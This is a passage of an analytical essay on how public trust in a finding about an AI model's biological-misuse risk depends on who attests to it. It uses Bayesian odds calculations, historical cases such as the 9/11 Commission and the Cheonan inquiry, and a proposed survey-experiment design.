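The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how far a single agency could move each party. It needs h, the probability that a listener gives to the attester's being independent, and a, the chance that an independent attester is right, which is again 90%. In spring 2026, 67% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats trusted the CDC's health recommendations. Using those shares as stand-ins for h, a CDC finding of "no serious uplift" multiplies the odds of that claim as follows:

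Republicans: (0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33) / (0.67 × 0.1 + 0.33) = 0.933 / 0.397 = 2.35

Democrats: (0.34 × 0.9 + 0.66) / (0.34 × 0.1 + 0.66) = 0.966 / 0.694 = 1.39

Someone who started at even odds would end at about 70% with the Republican figure and 58% with the Democratic one.

These numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast, because the calculation treats a share of people as a probability. If 67% of Republicans were certain that the CDC was independent and the other 33% were certain that it was not, their average belief would rise to 77% instead of 70%. The same assumption gives 64% for Democrats instead of 58%. People can also trust an agency's health advice and still doubt its independence.

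### Why the combination matters

Suppose a listener thinks each of two attesters has a 50% chance of being independent. Each runs its own tests, and an independent one is right 90% of the time. A suspected minimiser is an attester that, if it isn't independent, would always say "no serious uplift". When one suspected minimiser says this, the listener's odds that it is true are multiplied by 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7. How much a second attester adds depends on who controls it.

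**Two agencies under one controller.** If the same president can pressure both agencies, either both are independent or neither is. Both will say "no serious uplift" with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 = 0.905 if that is true, and 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 = 0.505 if it is false. The multiplier is 0.905 / 0.505, or about 1.8, so the second agency adds almost nothing.

If two agencies under separate controllers attest to the same claim, and the listener's doubts about one have no bearing on the other, the combined multiplier is (0.95 / 0.55)² = 3.0. This raises even odds to a 75% probability.

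**A suspected minimiser and a suspected exaggerator.** A biased exaggerator would always say "serious uplift", so if it says "no serious uplift", it must be independent. Its statement multiplies the odds of no serious uplift by 0.45 / 0.05, or 9. If the minimiser says the same, the combined multiplier is (0.95 / 0.55) × 9 = 15.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 94%.

All of this depends on the attesters running separate tests. If they judge the same results, they can all be wrong for the same reason. Adding a second attester can then remove doubts about the attesters' honesty, but not about the test.

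| Who announces the finding | "No serious uplift", separate tests | "No serious uplift", one shared test | "Serious uplift", separate tests | "Serious uplift", one shared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suspected minimiser | 1.7 | 1.7 | 9 | 9 |
| Two suspected minimisers, one controller | 1.8 | 1.7 | 81 | 9 |
| Two suspected minimisers, separate controllers | 3.0 | 2.8 | 81 | 9 |
| A suspected minimiser and a suspected exaggerator | 15.5 | 9 | 15.5 | 9 |

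When attesters share a test, no combination of them can beat 9, the figure a fully trusted attester would achieve alone. A pair of opponents reaches 9 whether the news is good or bad, but two suspected minimisers reach it only when the news is bad.

The figure of 81 deserves some scepticism because it assumes that two laboratories never make the same mistake. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as scientists share more data, methods and collaborators, they become more confident in one another's findings, but the findings become less likely to replicate. If one contractor writes the biology tasks for two AI institutes, the institutes' agreement may belong in the shared-test columns, even though each ran the tasks itself.

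Separate tests also have a drawback, because two honest attesters who are each right 90% of the time will disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If one is a suspected minimiser and the other a suspected exaggerator, a split verdict leaves the listener's estimate of the risk unchanged. If both are suspected minimisers under separate controllers, the alarming verdict multiplies the odds of serious uplift by 9 and the reassuring one divides them by only 1.7, so a split raises the odds by a factor of about 5. Since the public hears two contradictory announcements in either case, the attesters should decide beforehand how to handle a disagreement, such as by publishing both results and commissioning a third test.

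### Four options

| Option | If the finding is reassuring | If the finding is alarming | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | Weak among people who suspect it of minimising | Strong among the same people | One dismissal or order can silence it |
| Agencies from different countries | Better, if neither government can lean on the other | Strong, unless people suspect both of seeking new rules | Allies may look like one side |
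| A panel named by both parties | Strong if unanimous | Strong if unanimous | Members may agree on vague wording |
| Known opponents who sign jointly | Strongest | Strong, but not much needed if a suspected minimiser will say it | Hard to recruit, and they may not agree |

An alarming finding about an American model would be fairly easy to vouch for at present. If an agency under a president who favours the industry announced that the industry's leading model was dangerous, Democrats would have little reason to doubt it, and neither would most Republicans unless Trump attacked the finding. A reassuring finding would be harder to vouch for, and known opponents are the best choice for that.

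For AI biorisk, the opponents might be a biosecurity researcher who has called for strict limits on models and a laboratory scientist who has publicly called the danger overblown. Each would bring a team and run separate tests. Few people would recognise either name, so most of the benefit would be lost unless the announcement stated what each had argued before.

A panel named by both parties comes second, and could include such opponents. Using agencies from different countries is more useful for guarding against one government's interference than for impressing voters.

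### How audiences have received joint reviews

The 9/11 Commission is the best-known American panel appointed by both parties. Its Republican chairman, Thomas Kean, thought it had been "set up to fail" because party leaders had appointed five members from each side and wanted a report in the middle of a presidential campaign, according to the History News Network's *When Government Writes History*. Yet Pew Research Center's *9/11 Commission has Bipartisan Support* (2004) found that 61% of Americans approved of its work and 24% disapproved, with approval at 62% among Republicans and 61% among Democrats.

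Pew interviewed people in the two weeks before the final report came out, so those figures measure approval of the inquiry rather than belief in its conclusions. Lawfare's *Bipartisan Investigations* suggests that the report's unanimity was perhaps the main reason both parties found it credible, and notes that both presidential candidates promised to carry out its recommendations.

The 9/11 Commission softened its report to reach unanimity. It decided not to assign blame to individuals, according to The New York Review of Books. Its general counsel, Daniel Marcus, spoke of the report "pulling its punches" to get everyone's agreement, the History News Network reports. In *An Old Schism Haunts the 9/11 Commission*, Holland calls the result a "bipartisan dive". An AI panel under the same pressure might agree that a model "raises important questions" without ever saying whether it gives serious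 uplift.

Tama drew on more than 200 interviews in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* and concluded that commissions are most valuable in a crisis, when politicians feel pressure to act but can't agree on how. A panel that reviewed AI models every few months outside a crisis would have less of that pressure behind it.

#### A check on confidential data

A dispute over air pollution is closer to the problem of withheld evidence. In the 1990s, two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on them for new limits in 1997. Harvard would not release the raw data from one, the Six Cities study, because its researchers had promised participants confidentiality. When Douglas Dockery, one of the researchers, went to Washington to explain this to Congress, protesters in white coats met him with signs demanding the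 data. An industry-backed group employed the protesters, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society, which held the data for the other study, then asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent check. The institute gets about half its money from the EPA and half from vehicle and engine makers, so both sides of the argument funded it. It appointed an expert panel, which chose a team from the University of Ottawa by competition. An advisory board of interested parties suggested questions, and a separate panel reviewed the results.

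The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) confirmed the main findings. The original Six Cities researchers had estimated that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and the new team got 28%. For the Cancer Society's study, the figures were 17% and 18%. But the link with fine particles weakened when the new team allowed for sulphur dioxide, and the team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

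Opponents still objected. Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* complained that the report had arrived three years after the rules were final and that its results were not quite what supporters claimed. The campaign against "secret science" was still going when Trump first took office in 2017. Inside Climate News reports that his appointees replaced every member of the EPA's advisory committee on clean air, and that the new members disagreed about whether fine particles cause early death. By then, dozens of other studies had supported the link.

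The check showed that a careful attester can give regulators and other scientists good reason to rely on data they cannot see. It didn't persuade people with a strong interest in the opposite answer, and there seems to be no poll showing what the wider public thought of it. An attester that reported on an AI model three years late would be describing a model no longer in use.

#### Several countries, one side

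In March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank near the sea border with North Korea, and 46 sailors died. South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and in May the joint group announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. A Seoul National University survey found that fewer than a third of South Koreans trusted the findings. A newspaper poll the following year found that 68% believed the government's account, so either trust grew or the two questions measured different things.

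*Rethinking the Prospects for Korean Democracy* (2013), which itself rejects the torpedo finding, blames the way the government set up the investigation. The defence ministry ran it, although the military was a party to the disaster. The first team had six civilians among 82 members. A later version had 27 civilians, but most came from state institutes or military contractors, and the foreign experts were soldiers or officials. When one member, Shin Sang-cheol, publicly disagreed with the group's conclusion, the ministry asked parliament to remove him for "arousing public mistrust".

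Foreign audiences were harder still to convince. Ching notes in *Cheonan sceptics* that China and Russia did not accept the finding. When a South Korean legislator's staff surveyed a few hundred Chinese people, 22% held South Korea responsible, 16% the United States and 11% North Korea (The Korea Times, 2010). For someone in Beijing, three of the four foreign partners were American or close American allies. People there could respond the same way to a joint finding on AI by the US institute and UK AISI.

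#### Opponents working together

In an adversarial collaboration, rival scientists carry out research jointly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects. They described more work at the start than in an ordinary project, little personal conflict, and better debates after publication. The projects usually led to a fuller understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. But all 29 scholars had completed a project, so the study can't show how many pairs gave up. It also did not measure whether outsiders believed the results.

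Opponents seldom change each other's minds. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Kahneman says that neither he nor his opponent did, and that to a good approximation people never change their minds "about anything that matters". This needn't worry someone choosing attesters, because the opponents have to agree only on what a test showed. If both are stubborn, their agreement on that is stronger evidence.

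Attesters have to decide in advance what would count as serious uplift. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) proposes a template for disputes that experiments can't easily resolve. Rivals agree on a condition for progress and publish only once they have met it. Attesters could also agree on such a condition, but they shouldn't make publication depend on meeting it, because people who know about a test will draw their own conclusions if no result is published.

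### Testing the choice

A survey experiment can show whether a proposed set of attesters works before anyone depends on it. *Processing political misinformation* offers a design to copy. In July 2016, participants saw true and false statements by Donald Trump, each with an explanation of whether it was accurate. The study randomly attributed the same explanations to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan fact-checking website. Participants rated their belief in each statement before and after the explanation.

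An experiment on AI attesters would use one short finding about an invented model, written in a reassuring and an alarming version. Each participant would read one version, either with the developer alone vouching for it or under one of the four options, which makes ten groups, or arms. The researchers would tell everyone afterwards that the model was not real.

The number of people needed follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 55% at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs:

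(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01 ≈ 390

Each arm needs 390 people from each party, because the question is whether the set works for Republicans and Democrats separately. With ten arms, that is 7,800 people, or 11,700 if independents are included. Someone on a small budget could test only the two best options.

The difference may also be smaller than ten points, since the speaker mattered little in most of the earlier experiments. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,550 people per arm. Showing that an attester's effect is ten points larger in one party than in the other would take about 780.

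The main question should be whether participants believe the finding. Trust in the messenger is a poor substitute because, in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, trust shifted much more than support did. A second question could measure h directly: "If the tests had shown the opposite, how likely is it that this body would have said so?"

Researchers should decide in advance how they will choose the best set of attesters. A sensible rule is to compare each set's credibility in the party that believes it less and choose the set that scores highest, since a high average could hide a party that believes none of it. It would also be worth showing some participants an attack on the attester by a politician from their own party, because a set that loses its lead once someone criticises it isn't much use.

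### Planning for a change of government

Partisans expect their trust to change with the presidency. In 2025, *Many Americans say they will lose trust in public health recommendations*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, found that 76% of Democrats expected to trust public health recommendations less under the new leaders, while 57% of Republicans expected to trust them more.

The effect on a single attester can be large. In spring 2025, 92% of Democrats trusted the CDC. With that share as a stand-in for h, the formula raises confidence in "no serious uplift" from 50% to 84%. A year later, 34% of Democrats trusted the agency, and the formula raises confidence only to 58%. The CDC's word could lose that much force even if its laboratories had not changed.

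At least one attester should therefore be a body whose leaders the president doesn't appoint. Its access to the evidence should rest on a contract that runs past the next election, and it should keep its own copy of the records, so that a new administration can't end the work by closing an office. Whoever runs the scheme should repeat the survey within a few months of each change of president. If a Democrat wins in 2028, Republicans could come to suspect the federal agencies of exaggerating, and a set of attesters that was balanced under Trump would no longer be balanced.

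### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Early sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A signatory is dismissed | Officials question the person's loyalty or past employers | Lodge the signed finding with a second body before announcing it |
| A dissent leaks | Members object in private messages but not in the minutes | Publish the dissent with the verdict |
| The developer narrows access | Summaries arrive in place of raw records | Refuse to issue a finding, and say why |
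| Two attesters share one source | Their reports use the same tasks or contractor | Count them as one, or run a new test |
| The verdict becomes meaningless | Words such as "serious uplift" vanish between drafts | Vote on the original sentence |
| An attester takes sides in an election | Its leaders endorse a candidate or speak at party events | Replace it before the next model |

A dismissal does the most damage between the test and the announcement, when nobody outside knows the finding. Both the US institute and the CDC have had directors who lasted less than a month, so it is a bad idea to rely on one official staying in the job.

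A dissent is less dangerous than it looks. Shin's disagreement did damage partly because the ministry tried to remove him, which suggested it had something to hide. If a panel publishes its minority view, it no longer appears unanimous, but journalists have no hidden disagreement to uncover.

### Whether seeking belief crowds out accuracy

A critic could object that a government that picks attesters because people will believe them may end up with bodies that are popular but wrong, or with a committee that says only what all its members can agree on. Worse, the same procedure would help a dishonest government find the most persuasive witness for a false claim.

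In the model, agreement between two opponents can persuade listeners more than it should. If the opponents are right only 70% of the time instead of 90%, their joint finding of "no serious uplift" should multiply the odds by (0.85 / 0.65) × (0.35 / 0.15), or about 3, rather than 15.5. A single universally trusted attester that was right 90% of the time would multiply the odds by three times as much. But listeners can't see how accurate the opponents are. They will respond to the fact that two rivals agree, and may end up 94% confident when the evidence justifies only 75%.

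The order of the steps partly answers this objection. Competence and access are checked before belief, so the survey is used only to choose among bodies that could do the work. Appointing the attesters before the tests also makes it harder to shop for a convenient verdict. Belief still matters alongside accuracy, because a correct warning that half the country dismisses may protect nobody.

The pressure to compromise is harder to deal with, as the 9/11 Commission's experience shows. Attesters can reduce it by writing down their conclusions separately before they meet, and by being free to publish a split verdict. If no competent group of attesters can convince both parties, it is better to publish the accurate finding anyway and accept that many people won't believe it.
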